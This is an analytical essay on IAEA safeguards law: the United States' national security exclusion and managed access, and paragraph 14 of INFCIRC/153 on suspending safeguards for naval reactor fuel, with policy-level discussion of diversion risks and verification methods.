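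The Department of Defense applies the exclusion broadly. Its *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019) defines activities of direct national security significance to include almost anything the department does or used to do, down to training, supply and personnel. The department also excludes other organisations' buildings if they are so close to a defence site that a visit might expose the site. When officials lack the information to judge a facility, they exclude it until they get that information, so an exclusion may mean only that a review is unfinished. Brooks assured senators that the exclusion was not for mere inconvenience, but under these definitions the requirement that significance be "direct" hardly limits what the department can exclude.

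Managed access is the milder alternative to the exclusion. A side agreement with the IAEA lists the measures the United States may take: removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, restricting instruments and samples to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain areas. According to the State Department, managed access suits an installation where unclassified civil work takes place beside secret work and officials are confident that these measures will protect the secrets. The Department of Defense tells its staff to rely on managed access as far as possible during a visit and to apply the exclusion only when it would fail. Article 1(c) does not repeat the requirement that inspectors still be able to provide credible assurance, so it appears to let the United States impose tighter limits than other states may.

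### What the Senate and Congress required

The Senate approved the protocol on 31 March 2004 with two conditions and eight understandings. According to the Committee, the conditions required the President to certify that rules for the exclusion and for managed access would be in force within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. The rules had to follow principles that officials had shown the Committee in classified briefings. The President also had to certify that staff at sensitive declared sites would receive security training in time, and that officials would finish assessing each site's vulnerability. The government had made ten such assessments in 1999 and 2000 but had since abandoned the assumptions behind them.

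These conditions concern the President's relations with the Senate, and the government did not need to send them to the IAEA. They mostly guard against inspectors seeing too much. The classified principles may also stop officials from excluding too much, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. The protocol lets the United States exclude sensitive places, but the law requires it to exclude any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government may not declare such a site or open it to inspection. Managed access therefore applies mainly to less sensitive places nearby.

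The law also bans environmental sampling anywhere in the United States unless the President reports to Congress that the sampling is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state and will not expose any activity, location or information of direct national security significance. Setting a good example does not count as necessary, which is odd because Congress's *Findings* in the U.S. Code say that the United States joined the protocol to demonstrate its commitment to non-proliferation.

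The sampling ban relies on Article 1(b), which excludes only cases where secrets are at risk. But the ban would also forbid taking a harmless sample from a civil laboratory if the only purpose was to encourage other countries. Congress seems to have used the exclusion more widely than its wording allows.

### A building beside a weapons laboratory

Suppose scientists do civil research on centrifuges in a building next to a weapons laboratory, and the Energy Department has declared the building. The Netherlands tells the IAEA that a Dutch company shipped 40 rotor tubes there. The IAEA asks the United States to confirm the shipment, and the United States reports 30 tubes. The IAEA gives the United States a chance to explain, finds the explanation inadequate and requests access to count the tubes.

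An American host team meets the inspectors and negotiates what they may see. The team clears away papers, covers a test rig, switches off the screens and chooses a route with no view of the weapons laboratory. The inspectors cannot take dust samples unless the President has reported to Congress, but they can look around and check shipping records. They find 40 rotor tubes, ten of them in a storeroom. They now know that the American figure was wrong and that all the tubes are in the building, and they did not need to learn what is under the cover or what happens next door to establish this.

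Suppose the Defense Department's representatives on the host team decide that no route would protect the laboratory. Their instructions are to look for another way to satisfy the IAEA and, if they cannot find one, to withhold their agreement and refer the matter upwards. If the deadline for access arrives before the dispute is settled, they must apply the exclusion by default. The inspectors then know only that the Dutch reported 40 tubes, the Americans reported 30 and the United States refused entry. The other ten could be in the storeroom or in the weapons laboratory, or the American report could contain a typing error. The refusal does not help the inspectors choose between these explanations, since the officials may simply have run out of time.

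If a non-nuclear-weapon state left a question like this unanswered, the IAEA might be unable to conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws no such conclusion for the United States, so the US government loses little by refusing to answer.

If the United States had left the building out of its declaration, the IAEA would have learned of it only from the Dutch report. Without a foreign shipment, the inspectors would not have known to ask about the building.

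### The other four protocols

The other nuclear-weapon states used exclusions less because they had promised less. The table follows the comparison by Uribe and colleagues, which describes the British protocol as it stood before the United Kingdom left Euratom.

| State | In force | What the state declares | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2009 | Everything in the model, except what it excludes | Yes, except where it excludes access |
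| United Kingdom | 2004 | Mainly work with or for non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes, with limits |
| France | 2004 | Mainly work with or for non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes, with limits |
| Russia | 2007 | Mainly work with or for non-nuclear-weapon states | None |
| China | 2002 | Mainly work with or for non-nuclear-weapon states | None |

The Russian protocol also has an exclusion, for cases that would endanger the country's security or "the national interest". This is wider than the American wording, but there is less for it to exclude because the Russian protocol allows no complementary access. Uribe and colleagues point out that much of what Russia and China report duplicates what their foreign partners already tell the IAEA. Two reports of the same shipment can still expose a discrepancy, as in the rotor tube example, but neither the Russian nor the Chinese protocol would let an inspector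 go and count the tubes.

### Whether a state can breach an exclusion that it judges itself

Suppose an American official invoked the exclusion to hide an embarrassing waste spill that had nothing to do with national security. This would be a misuse of the clause, but the IAEA could not prove it without seeing inside the building. If the state that invokes the exclusion has the final say on whether it applies, as the United States maintains, then any refusal is lawful once the government declares it necessary, and the state seems to be bound only when it wants to be.

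Article 1(b) arguably sets a more objective test, because it excludes "only instances" where access to sensitive activities would result, and whether access would result is a question of fact. On that reading, the IAEA's Board could object to an exclusion made in bad faith. This reading is legally plausible, but the Board would need evidence about the place it could not inspect.

A better defence of the exclusion is that it could not help the United States evade an underlying duty, because there was none. The U.S. Code describes American implementation of the protocol as "completely voluntary", and since the NPT lets the United States have nuclear weapons, an excluded building cannot conceal a forbidden weapons programme. The exclusion denies other countries some information they might have liked, but not the means to check a promise to disarm.

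This defence is right about the NPT, but it goes too far if it implies that the protocol imposes no duties. The United States chose to join, and it must now file declarations on time and answer questions about them. The exclusion allows it to leave things out, but not to make false statements about what it declares. For example, if it reported 30 rotor tubes while knowing there were 40, it could hardly justify the false number on national security grounds.

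The defence also depends on the special position of the nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear-weapon state has promised not to make nuclear weapons, and a right to close any building without explanation would let it hide a breach of that promise. Under the Model Additional Protocol, such a state can instead use managed access, provided inspectors can still resolve the question that prompted their visit.

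## Paragraph 14: withdrawing nuclear material for a permitted military use

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a non-nuclear-weapon state take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid. No state has yet concluded an arrangement under it, so the only evidence of what it means is its wording, the drafting committee's records and a few letters from IAEA officials.

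### Where the clause came from

On 1 September 1967, the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, proposed a compromise text for Article III of the NPT. Under it, non-nuclear-weapon states would accept safeguards to prevent diversion of nuclear energy "from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons or other nuclear ...". The final treaty uses the same words, which do not prohibit nuclear-powered warships. The U.S. Department of State released the proposal in 2018 as part of a once-secret account of the talks.

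It is less clear which governments wanted nuclear warships to stay lawful. Tariq Rauf, who used to coordinate verification policy in the office of the IAEA's Director General, writes in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) that Italy and West Germany were the main countries to take up the limit to peaceful activities in the NPT talks, and that they were then instrumental in getting paragraph 14 into the model agreement. He cites no document for this. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rauf, 2022) mentions interest in nuclear ships at the time and gives the German *Otto Hahn* and the Japanese *Mutsu* as examples, but these were commercial vessels and needed no military exemption. Rauf also found little about permitted military uses in the main unofficial history of the treaty, by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker. Some governments may plausibly have bargained to keep nuclear warships lawful, but there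 is little public evidence that they did.

The evidence is better for the committee of the IAEA's Board that drafted INFCIRC/153 in 1970 and 1971. The first principle in the Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) was that safeguards should have the "sole purpose" of verifying that material does not go from peaceful uses to explosives. A delegation with that aim had no reason to ask for inspections of warships. An early committee paper, which the IAEA (2022) quotes in a report on Australia's submarine plans, concluded from Articles II and III of the NPT that states could use safeguarded material "in military non-explosive applications". The paper made an exception for material that the IAEA had supplied or that carried a peaceful-use restriction, and Paragraph 14 contains both the permission and the exception.

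The Board approved the model agreement in 1971. The American government finished a detailed study of the negotiations in 1984 but kept it classified until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Rauf complained in 2022 that the IAEA had still not released the committee's own records. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, gives the fullest public account of those records in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). She cites them paragraph by paragraph, and much of what outsiders know about the drafters' intentions depends on her reading.

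Rauf doubts that the committee was entitled to draw its inference. He argues that only the NPT's members may interpret the treaty, and he could find no review conference at which they formally accepted INFCIRC/153. He has also asked whether the committee exceeded its mandate, since Article III does not mention the non-application of safeguards. His slides are in the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 June 2023 received from the Permanent Mission* (2023), which records a workshop on the subject held by China's mission in Vienna.

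Article III of the NPT requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, so striking out paragraph 14 would not bring submarine fuel under safeguards. Without the paragraph, a state could argue that it didn't have to notify the IAEA about its naval fuel, make an arrangement with the agency or provide any figures. The treaty's members have also had half a century to object to the clause, which appears in every comprehensive agreement based on the model.

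### What the state must do

Suppose a country holds highly enriched uranium containing 200 kg of uranium-235, or eight significant quantities, in a safeguarded store. It wants to make the uranium into a submarine core.

Paragraph 14 applies when a state "intends to exercise its discretion" to use material that should be under safeguards in a nuclear activity that does not require them. The state therefore decides whether to have a nuclear-powered submarine. The activity must be nuclear as well as military. Rockwood gives the example of depleted uranium in armour-piercing shells or tank armour, which is a military use but not a nuclear one, so paragraph 14 does not cover it.

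INFCIRC/153 does not define a "non-proscribed military activity". When Rauf asked the Secretariat about this in 1987, it replied that it knew of no formal definition. It understood that the drafters had thought naval propulsion the most likely use and that most of them, if not all, had favoured a narrow reading (quoted in Rauf 2023, *Run Silent! Run Deep! Sink IAEA Safeguards?*). A submarine therefore plainly qualifies, but a state that wanted to withdraw uranium for some other military reactor would have to argue its case with very little guidance.

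The state begins by informing the IAEA of the activity and giving two assurances. The first is that the military use will not break a promise, backed by IAEA safeguards, to use the material only for peaceful purposes. Such a promise may come from an IAEA supply project or an older item-specific agreement. Rockwood adds that it still binds the state even while the comprehensive agreement suspends the older safeguards. The government therefore needs to know where its 200 kg of uranium came from, and tracing it may take some work if it passed through several countries.

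In the second assurance, the state promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices while safeguards do not apply. The NPT already forbids this at all times, so the state takes on no new obligation. But the IAEA gets a statement about specific material, and if the uranium turned up somewhere else, the government would find that hard to explain.

Before withdrawing the uranium from safeguards, the state must also make an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. A navy may not know years ahead when it will load or remove a core, so an arrangement could name the event instead of a date. Silva (2023) points out in *Safeguards and the Nuclear-Powered Submarines of the NNWS* that there is no deadline for negotiating this arrangement.

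Safeguards then cease "only while" the material is in the military activity, and they apply again "as soon as" it goes back into a peaceful one, without a new decision by either side. According to Rockwood, the drafters agreed that transport, storage and reprocessing are peaceful activities even when the material has come out of a submarine. The spent fuel in the example would therefore come back under safeguards when it left the ship for a storage pond. The rule is less clear for a retired submarine that lies at a naval dock for ten years with the core still inside, because the navy could call it a warship and the IAEA could reasonably call it a storage site.

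While the fuel is at sea, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the "total quantity and composition" of all such material in the country. The state must send figures but need not admit inspectors, since routine inspections are among the safeguards that have ceased. Because the duty covers only the total, the state could apparently report the uranium in its whole fleet as a single number. "Kept informed" implies more than one report, but the paragraph sets no interval. The fuel's composition changes as the reactor uses up uranium-235, so a report from the day of loading would be badly out of date after a few years.

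Rockwood would leave these details to be settled in the arrangement. She suggests that the IAEA should decide how much detail to ask for by considering whether it could keep a material balance that inspectors could verify once the fuel returned.

The state must report exports too, because withdrawn material might otherwise never return to safeguards. If the state sent its spent core to a nuclear-weapon state for storage, no safeguards would automatically apply there. Rockwood recommends that the arrangement require the exporter to make any transfer conditional on safeguards in the receiving country. If the state sold its submarine, fuel included, to another non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, the buyer should have to make its own arrangement. A sale to a country outside the NPT would be the worst case, because lawyers could dispute whether the treaty requires safeguards on a fuelled warship,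 and even if it did, the IAEA would have no way of checking. The seller could close this gap by promising in its arrangement to transfer the material only under safeguards.

Paragraph 14 exempts nuclear material, not a whole submarine programme. A prototype naval reactor on land is still a nuclear facility that the state must declare, and Rockwood finds no right to exempt it just because it serves the navy. A state with an Additional Protocol must also declare its nuclear fuel cycle research and the factories that make certain nuclear equipment, whether they serve a power company or the navy. Inspectors may therefore learn a good deal about the industry that made the fuel even if they cannot see the fuel itself.

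### Suspension rather than termination

Safeguards on nuclear material can end under paragraphs 11 to 13 of INFCIRC/153, but paragraph 14 only suspends them.

| Paragraph | What happens to the material | What the IAEA does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | It is used up, too dilute to matter or practically impossible to recover | Determines that this is so | Safeguards end |
| 12 | It goes to another country | Ends safeguards once the recipient takes responsibility, and records the transfer | Any safeguards depend on the recipient's obligations |
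| 13 | It goes into a non-nuclear product, such as an alloy or a ceramic | Agrees with the state when safeguards may end | Safeguards end |
| 14 | It goes into a permitted military nuclear activity | Agrees an arrangement with the state | The state reports totals, and safeguards later return |

The first three paragraphs release the state because the material no longer matters much for weapons or because another country has become responsible for it. Neither reason applies to submarine fuel. The country in the example still has 200 kg of uranium-235 and is still responsible for it, so it must keep reporting the total.

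Under the opening words of paragraph 14, the uranium is still material "which is required to be safeguarded" until the state follows the procedure. If the state moved it to a naval factory without an arrangement, it would breach the safeguards agreement, even if all of the uranium went into a submarine. The Board could then act under paragraph 19, since inspectors could not verify that no material that ought to be under safeguards had been diverted.

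Both kinds of release are involved when the core comes back. Suppose it returns with 110 kg of uranium-235. The reactor should have used up the other 90 kg, but safeguards on that material can end only when the IAEA determines that it was used up. The IAEA would presumably have to determine this after decades without access, and 90 kg is more than three significant quantities.

### When the military activity begins

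Uranium for a submarine core goes through enrichment, storage, transport and fuel fabrication before it enters the reactor. Paragraph 14 suspends safeguards only while the material is in the military activity, but it does not specify at which of these stages that activity starts.

A government might say that the military activity starts as soon as the uranium is earmarked for the navy. It could argue that the activity is the whole naval programme, because the enrichment plant, the store and the factory all serve the submarine. The wording does not rule this out, since it mentions no stage of the fuel cycle. In the 1980s Canada considered such an arrangement for its planned submarines, under which uranium would have left safeguards before it was enriched.

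According to the records that Rockwood cites, the drafters rejected such an early start. They agreed that transport and storage are peaceful activities, as are processes that "merely change the chemical or isotopic composition" of the material, such as enrichment and reprocessing. None of these is intrinsically military, so a state cannot use paragraph 14 to take them out of safeguards. The Secretariat likewise told Rauf in a 1987 letter that enrichment or reprocessing to produce naval fuel would remain under safeguards. When Canada enquired, the Secretariat wanted withdrawal to happen as late as possible.

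This understanding is weaker because the committee left it out of the text. A government that disliked it could argue that it had ratified the agreement, not the committee's minutes, some of which it may never have seen. Still, the words "only while" support the drafters' reading. Uranium hexafluoride in an enrichment plant is not being used for propulsion, and it could still go to a power station or be enriched further in the same plant for a bomb.

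Fuel fabrication is a harder case. Besides changing the uranium's composition, a fabrication plant gives the fuel a particular shape and structure, which are military secrets for a naval reactor. Fabrication could therefore be seen as the first specifically military step, but one could equally argue that the fuel is still in a factory rather than a ship, and that inspectors routinely apply safeguards at fuel plants. Rockwood does not choose a point for withdrawal, and she expects it to be difficult to fix one this late in the fuel cycle because the IAEA has no right to the classified information that would show what is happening inside the plant.

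A finished submarine core in storage raises the same problem. If storage is peaceful, the core should stay under safeguards until it is loaded into the reactor. The navy will object that inspectors could learn the core's design. Paragraph 14 does bar the IAEA's agreement from involving classified knowledge, but that does not make storage a military activity. The country might be able to protect its secrets without removing the material from safeguards, perhaps by putting the fuel factory or core in a special balance area like those that protect commercial secrets.

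The stage at which safeguards stop affects how much uranium is outside them and in what form. Suppose it takes two years to turn the 200 kg into a core. If safeguards stop when the uranium leaves the enrichment plant, the state has eight significant quantities in bulk form outside safeguards for those two years, whereas the IAEA normally aims to detect a loss of such material within a month. If safeguards stop when the core goes into the reactor, the uranium is already in finished fuel, which would have to be taken apart before the uranium could be used in a weapon. The drafters' understanding covers every step before fabrication, and the phrase "only while" supports keeping safeguards until loading. The text is unclear about fabrication itself, so an arrangement would have to specify whether safeguards apply during that step.

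### Whether the IAEA can refuse

Under the last part of paragraph 14, each arrangement "shall be made in agreement with the Agency". The IAEA's agreement may not involve "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity" or deal with how the navy uses the material.

A government could argue that paragraph 14 leaves the IAEA with a mostly administrative role. The state decides how to use the material. The IAEA's agreement "shall be given as promptly as possible", which sounds like a duty to agree, and it can cover only timing, procedure, reporting and the like. So if the state has given its assurances and proposed a sensible reporting schedule, the IAEA would have no grounds to refuse. It certainly could not refuse because it thought the submarine unnecessary or likely to start an arms race.

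However, requiring the IAEA's agreement would be meaningless if the IAEA could not withhold it. "As promptly as possible" concerns how fast the IAEA must act, and agreeing to a bad proposal may not be possible at all. Paragraph 2 requires the IAEA to ensure that safeguards apply to all material in peaceful activities. It would fail in that duty if it agreed to let a state withdraw its uranium before enrichment.

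The list of subjects for the arrangement is also open-ended. In INFCIRC/153 it ends with "etc.", and in the IAEA's standard text for actual agreements it includes "inter alia", according to Rockwood. (Brazil's Article 13 has neither, so it is slightly more restrictive.) The IAEA can argue that the open-ended wording leaves room to negotiate over measurements before withdrawal, seals or checks on the fuel's return, as long as they do not expose how the submarine works.

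The better reading is that the IAEA can reject the terms of an arrangement but not the submarine itself. This fits both halves of the sentence. It also gives the IAEA some bargaining power, because the uranium stays under safeguards until there is an arrangement, so delay hurts the state that wants to withdraw it. The United States has a far stronger position under its voluntary offer, because it can withdraw material just by giving notice.

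However, the distinction between approving the terms and approving the submarine may not hold in a real negotiation. The IAEA might insist on measuring the core before it is loaded, and the navy might reply that the measurement would reveal the core's design. The IAEA would then have to either hold out, which would in effect block the submarine, or let the uranium leave safeguards without a final measurement.

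The scope of the arrangement then depends largely on who decides what is classified. That question was still open in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), which records a later Chinese workshop. Rockwood assumes that the state decides. If so, a government could use secrecy to narrow the arrangement, much as the United States can use its national security exclusion, except that the IAEA could still refuse to sign.

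If the state and the IAEA cannot agree, INFCIRC/153 lets either ask for consultations, and the state can ask the Board to consider the question. If that fails, either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators. Each side chooses one, those two choose a chairman, and the arbitrators' decision binds both sides. The state could ask them to rule that the IAEA was withholding its agreement without good reason, and the IAEA could ask whether a fuel factory is a military activity. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought that disputes over the clause belonged in this procedure, while others wanted the member states to settle the clause's meaning first. A state cannot, however, use arbitration to challenge a finding by the Board under paragraph 19.

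There is also some doubt about whether "the Agency" means the Secretariat or the Board. In 1978 Australia asked the Director General to confirm that the Board would consider any use of paragraph 14. He replied that the Secretariat would have to report to the Board every notification, every arrangement and every breach of the procedure that it knew of. It would then be for the Board "to take the appropriate action". He circulated both letters to the Board that July as GOV/INF/347, which Rockwood summarises. His reply did not settle whether the Board must approve an arrangement, and governments still disagree about it.

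Silva argues that paragraph 14 leaves no gap in the non-proliferation system because a state has to negotiate with the IAEA. He thinks the system lacks only a model for the procedures, since no state has reached this point before. He is right that a state cannot just announce a submarine program and remove the fuel from safeguards, but a duty to negotiate does not guarantee a good result. The critics he answers complain that the texts are vague, and vague texts could let a determined government negotiate weak terms.

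### Transfers from one military to another

In the example, the uranium was under safeguards before it became naval fuel. The navy of a non-nuclear-weapon state could also receive a complete reactor, with the fuel sealed inside, from the navy of a nuclear-weapon state. That uranium would never have been in a civil plant in the receiving country, and it might never have been under safeguards anywhere.

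It can reasonably be argued that this fuel never enters safeguards. Article III of the NPT and paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153 cover only material in peaceful activities. Paragraph 14 applies to material that is "required to be safeguarded", and fuel that passes from one navy to another does not seem to be. There would then be nothing to withdraw and no need for an arrangement. The supplier might not have to report the transfer either. The nuclear-weapon states have promised to notify the IAEA of nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes, and Rockwood finds nothing in their voluntary offers that corresponds to paragraph 14. On this view, a non-nuclear-weapon state could receive several hundred kilograms of weapon-usable uranium without either government having to tell the IAEA.

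The contrary argument starts from paragraph 34 of INFCIRC/153, which sets the point at which safeguards begin. The full procedures apply to uranium pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, whether the state produces or imports it, and to imports of anything made from it later in the fuel cycle. Paragraph 34 does not restrict this to material for peaceful use. A state need not report less refined material if the purpose is "specifically non-nuclear", but fuelling a submarine reactor is a nuclear purpose. On this reading, the fuel comes under safeguards when it enters the country, and the state must then use paragraph 14 to withdraw it from safeguards.

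The drafting records support the same conclusion. The committee recorded that states should consult the IAEA about the permitted military use of any nuclear material, "whether or not the material was initially under safeguards". According to Rockwood, it also changed the Secretariat's draft of paragraph 14 to remove any suggestion that a state could keep material out of the agreement by assigning it to the military at the moment of production.

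The weak point of this case is that paragraph 34 belongs to Part II of the agreement, whose purpose under paragraph 27 is to specify procedures for carrying out Part I. A government could object that a procedural rule cannot extend safeguards to military material when the basic undertaking in Part I is limited to peaceful activities. Rockwood herself makes the case cautiously, writing only that "it may be argued". The drafting records help to meet the objection because they concern paragraph 14, which is in Part I, but relying on them still means accepting something that the drafters could have written into the text and did not.

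The deciding argument against letting a military label keep imported uranium out of safeguards is that the same rule should then apply to uranium produced at home. A country could build an enrichment plant, assign it to the navy from the first day and never tell the IAEA that it existed. Comprehensive safeguards would then cover only what the government chose to call civil, which is close to what a nuclear-weapon state offers voluntarily. The drafters would hardly have written paragraph 14 if states could avoid it so easily.

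IAEA officials have tended toward the same view. When Canada considered a direct military transfer in the 1980s, the Director General thought it undesirable for both legal and policy reasons. The workshop summary that the IAEA circulated for China in 2023 includes the view that a state making such a transfer would still need to use paragraph 14. The summary lists opinions from the discussion and is not binding.

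The Secretariat worked out a procedure for imported reactors during its talks with Canada. The receiving state would notify the IAEA before the fabricated fuel or the reactor arrived, enter the fuel on its inventory, and then withdraw it from safeguards. The fuel might be under safeguards only briefly, and inspectors might not be able to measure uranium inside a sealed reactor. But the IAEA would have a record of the declared quantity from the start, and the state would have to account for that quantity when the submarine retired.

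## Can diversion be detected while the fuel is outside ordinary safeguards?

Critics of paragraph 14 call it a loophole. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Naval fuel may be usable in a nuclear weapon.
2. While it is naval fuel, ordinary safeguards on it are suspended.
3. A submarine is out of inspectors' reach for months at a time.
4. So a state could divert the fuel without anyone noticing.

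Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, calls the result a "safeguards gap" that creates a "diversion risk". Carlson (2021) makes the main counterargument in *IAEA Safeguards, the Naval “Loophole” and the AUKUS Proposal*, that the loophole is narrower than it looks. Carlson's premises are largely true of highly enriched fuel, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, and the argument overlooks the places where diversion would be easiest.

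### Testing the argument

Whether the first premise holds depends on which navy is involved. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched to about 93 per cent, which is weapon-grade. According to Shea (2017), in *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Russia and India use uranium enriched to about 40 to 60 per cent, France uses low-enriched uranium, and unofficial sources report that China does too.

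Even weapon-grade fuel must be processed before it can be used in a bomb. The fuel is clad in metal or ceramic (European Leadership Network, *The non-proliferation considerations of nuclear-powered submarines*, 2024), so a state would have to separate the uranium chemically. Once the reactor has run for some time, the fuel is also highly radioactive and would have to go through a reprocessing plant. These steps would delay a state but would not stop one that had built the plant in advance.

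The second premise is true of routine inspections. Rauf writes in an article for InDepthNews that the IAEA loses continuity of knowledge once the fuel is in the submarine and has to re-establish it when the fuel comes out. But the ban on nuclear weapons still applies, and Carlson sees no reason a state could not agree to other checks that protect its secrets. Shea finds nothing in paragraph 14 that prevents targeted checks outside the ordinary agreement. The premise therefore holds only until a state and the IAEA negotiate substitute checks.

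On the third premise, Carlson puts a typical patrol at 70 to 90 days. A 90-day patrol is longer than the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a loss of fresh highly enriched uranium and barely within the three-month goal for irradiated material. However, a crew could hardly unload a reactor at sea, and a submarine on patrol is normally using its fuel. Carlson regards a departure for sea as some evidence that the reactor works, although he asks whether a state could use an auxiliary diesel engine to hide an empty reactor. The time in dock matters more, and inspectors could in principle visit then.

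To remove the fuel from a submarine that has no refuelling hatch, a state would have to cut through a hull built to withstand enormous pressure, extract the fuel in a specialised facility and separate the uranium. The European Leadership Network argues that no state could do this before other countries reacted. The state would therefore have to do it in secret and hide the disappearance of a submarine worth billions of euros.

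This is a good reply to the worry about quick diversion, but it works less well against slow diversion. A submarine in a long refit is supposed to be out of service, and according to the same commentary, a state could gain a head start by claiming that secret maintenance was under way. A satellite image might show that the submarine was in dock but not what the workers were doing to it.

In both replies, the greater danger lies outside the submarine. In Carlson's scenarios, a state with a large enrichment plant could reconfigure it and remove several significant quantities of highly enriched uranium within days. It could also take low-enriched uranium from a stockpile awaiting fabrication into fuel and enrich it further in a secret plant. A submarine programme gives a government a respectable reason to own both the plant and the stockpile. Shea therefore recommends that no non-nuclear-weapon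 state use naval reactors to justify acquiring enrichment technology.

The loophole argument is therefore strongest for uranium that has not yet been made into fuel. Keeping safeguards in place until the fuel is loaded would probably prevent more diversion than any dockside device could detect.

### How many significant quantities

In May 2024 China's mission in Vienna held a workshop on Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The chair's summary, which the IAEA circulated, says the project would use 4 tonnes of uranium enriched to 93 to 97 per cent, enough for 160 nuclear explosive devices. That number comes from dividing 4,000 kg by 25 kg. But the 25 kg counts only the uranium-235:

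4,000 kg × 0.93 ÷ 25 kg = about 149 significant quantities

4,000 kg × 0.97 ÷ 25 kg = about 155 significant quantities

The error is small because the fuel is almost pure uranium-235. A larger uncertainty is how much uranium each submarine contains. Rauf estimates about 2 tonnes, which would make 16 tonnes for the eight submarines Australia plans.

A calculation from published reactor models gives a result much closer to the Chinese figure. Cogswell and Huber (2021), in *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, start from an engineering study of a core that produces 50 megawatts of heat and contains 174 kg of uranium-235. They triple these figures to represent a 150-megawatt submarine reactor. That gives 522 kg of uranium-235 in about 537 kg of uranium per submarine, or 4.3 tonnes of uranium for eight submarines. Rauf assumes a reactor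 of about 500 megawatts, which by the same scaling would need nearly 1.8 tonnes of uranium. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about the reactor's power, which outsiders can only estimate.

A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, so the calculation has to use the fuel's uranium-235 content rather than its total weight. A hypothetical core of 3,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19 per cent contains 570 kg of uranium-235, or 7.6 significant quantities. Dividing the total weight by 75 kg would give 40, more than five times the correct figure.

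| Core | Total uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched, 97.3 per cent, 150 megawatts | 537 kg | 522 kg | 21 |
| Invented low-enriched core, 19 per cent | 3,000 kg | 570 kg | 7.6 |
| Low-enriched, 7 per cent, 50 megawatts | 1,125 kg | 79 kg | 1.05 |

The last row uses a core described in *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Philippe, 2014). Its reactor has a third of the power of the one in the first row, so the two cores are not direct substitutes.

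The invented core contains more uranium-235 than the highly enriched one but counts for about a third as many significant quantities, because it would need further enrichment before use in a weapon. That is a real obstacle for a country without an enrichment plant, but the lower count may understate the risk from a country that has one. Cogswell and Huber note that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes nearly as much work as enriching it to 97 per cent, so anyone who diverted fuel at 19 per cent would already have most of the work done.

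### Sealed cores and refuelled cores

Some submarines carry a single reactor core for their whole life of about 30 years, sealed into a hull without refuelling hatches. Others are refuelled through a hatch every seven to ten years, or more often. The two designs create different opportunities to divert the fuel and to inspect it.

| | Sealed lifetime core | Refuelled core |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to divert fuel | Before installation, after removal, or by cutting the hull | From the fuel factory, the stores, or the submarine during refuelling |
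| Ways to inspect it | Measurement before sealing and after removal, with indirect checks in between | Measurement or counting at every refuelling, with seals on the hatch in between |

A submarine that serves for 30 years and refuels every eight will use four cores, so the state must make or buy four loads of fuel and later store them as spent fuel. Each load is an opportunity for diversion, but it also lets inspectors correct an earlier mistake. If a single sealed core lasts the submarine's whole service life, a false figure at the start could go uncorrected for 30 years.

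The better reactor design for safeguards depends on the country's other nuclear facilities. A country that imports sealed reactors and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant would gain little by cutting one open. If a country makes its own fuel, low-enriched fuel and an accessible hatch are better, because inspectors can then follow the uranium from the enrichment plant to the reactor and back.

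A state might also swap the core, replacing highly enriched fuel with low-enriched fuel and keeping the submarine running. Cogswell and Huber calculate that a core enriched to 7 per cent could in principle free up to 68 per cent of the original material. They think the swap would take considerable nuclear expertise, and Carlson doubts that the reactor would run on the substitute at all. Still, a check that showed only that the submarine had a working reactor would miss the swap.

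### Measuring the fuel before it is sealed in

Many of the methods that inspectors would need, such as item counts, seals and cameras, are well established at civil reactors, according to *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors. The study also mentions research reactors whose misuse IAEA safeguards failed to detect. None of Rauf, Shea, Philippe, or Cogswell and Huber reports a trial of their proposals on a naval reactor.

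For an imported reactor, Rauf wants the IAEA to verify the quantity and isotopic composition of the uranium at the supplier's site before the core is sealed. Inspectors would use non-destructive methods, measuring radiation from the fuel without taking it apart, as far as they could without exposing the design. Photographs, unique marks on the reactor and custody records would then help track the unit to the buyer.

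The site would be in a nuclear-weapon state, which can use its national security exclusion to keep inspectors out. A United Nations document records a remark at a 2003 meeting in Geneva that the US Navy would oppose intrusive verification of its highly enriched uranium. But Shea would require no verification of the fuel when it is loaded, provided the supplier loads it itself and reports each loading to the IAEA.

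Shea's version would be easier to negotiate, but it leaves the IAEA with a starting figure it has never checked. The supplier has little reason to help its customer build a bomb, so its word deserves some trust. But it is also a military partner of the state under inspection, so other governments may reasonably want better evidence.

For fuel that a country makes itself, Philippe proposes a factory with a "black box" at its centre, a closed area with a single point of access. Inspectors measure the uranium when it arrives in an unclassified form, and workers then turn it into fuel inside the closed area. Finished pieces leave in casks that hide their shape, and inspectors measure the uranium-235 in each cask by firing neutrons into it and recording the response. When production stops and no uncovered fuel remains, inspectors enter the closed area to look for leftover uranium.

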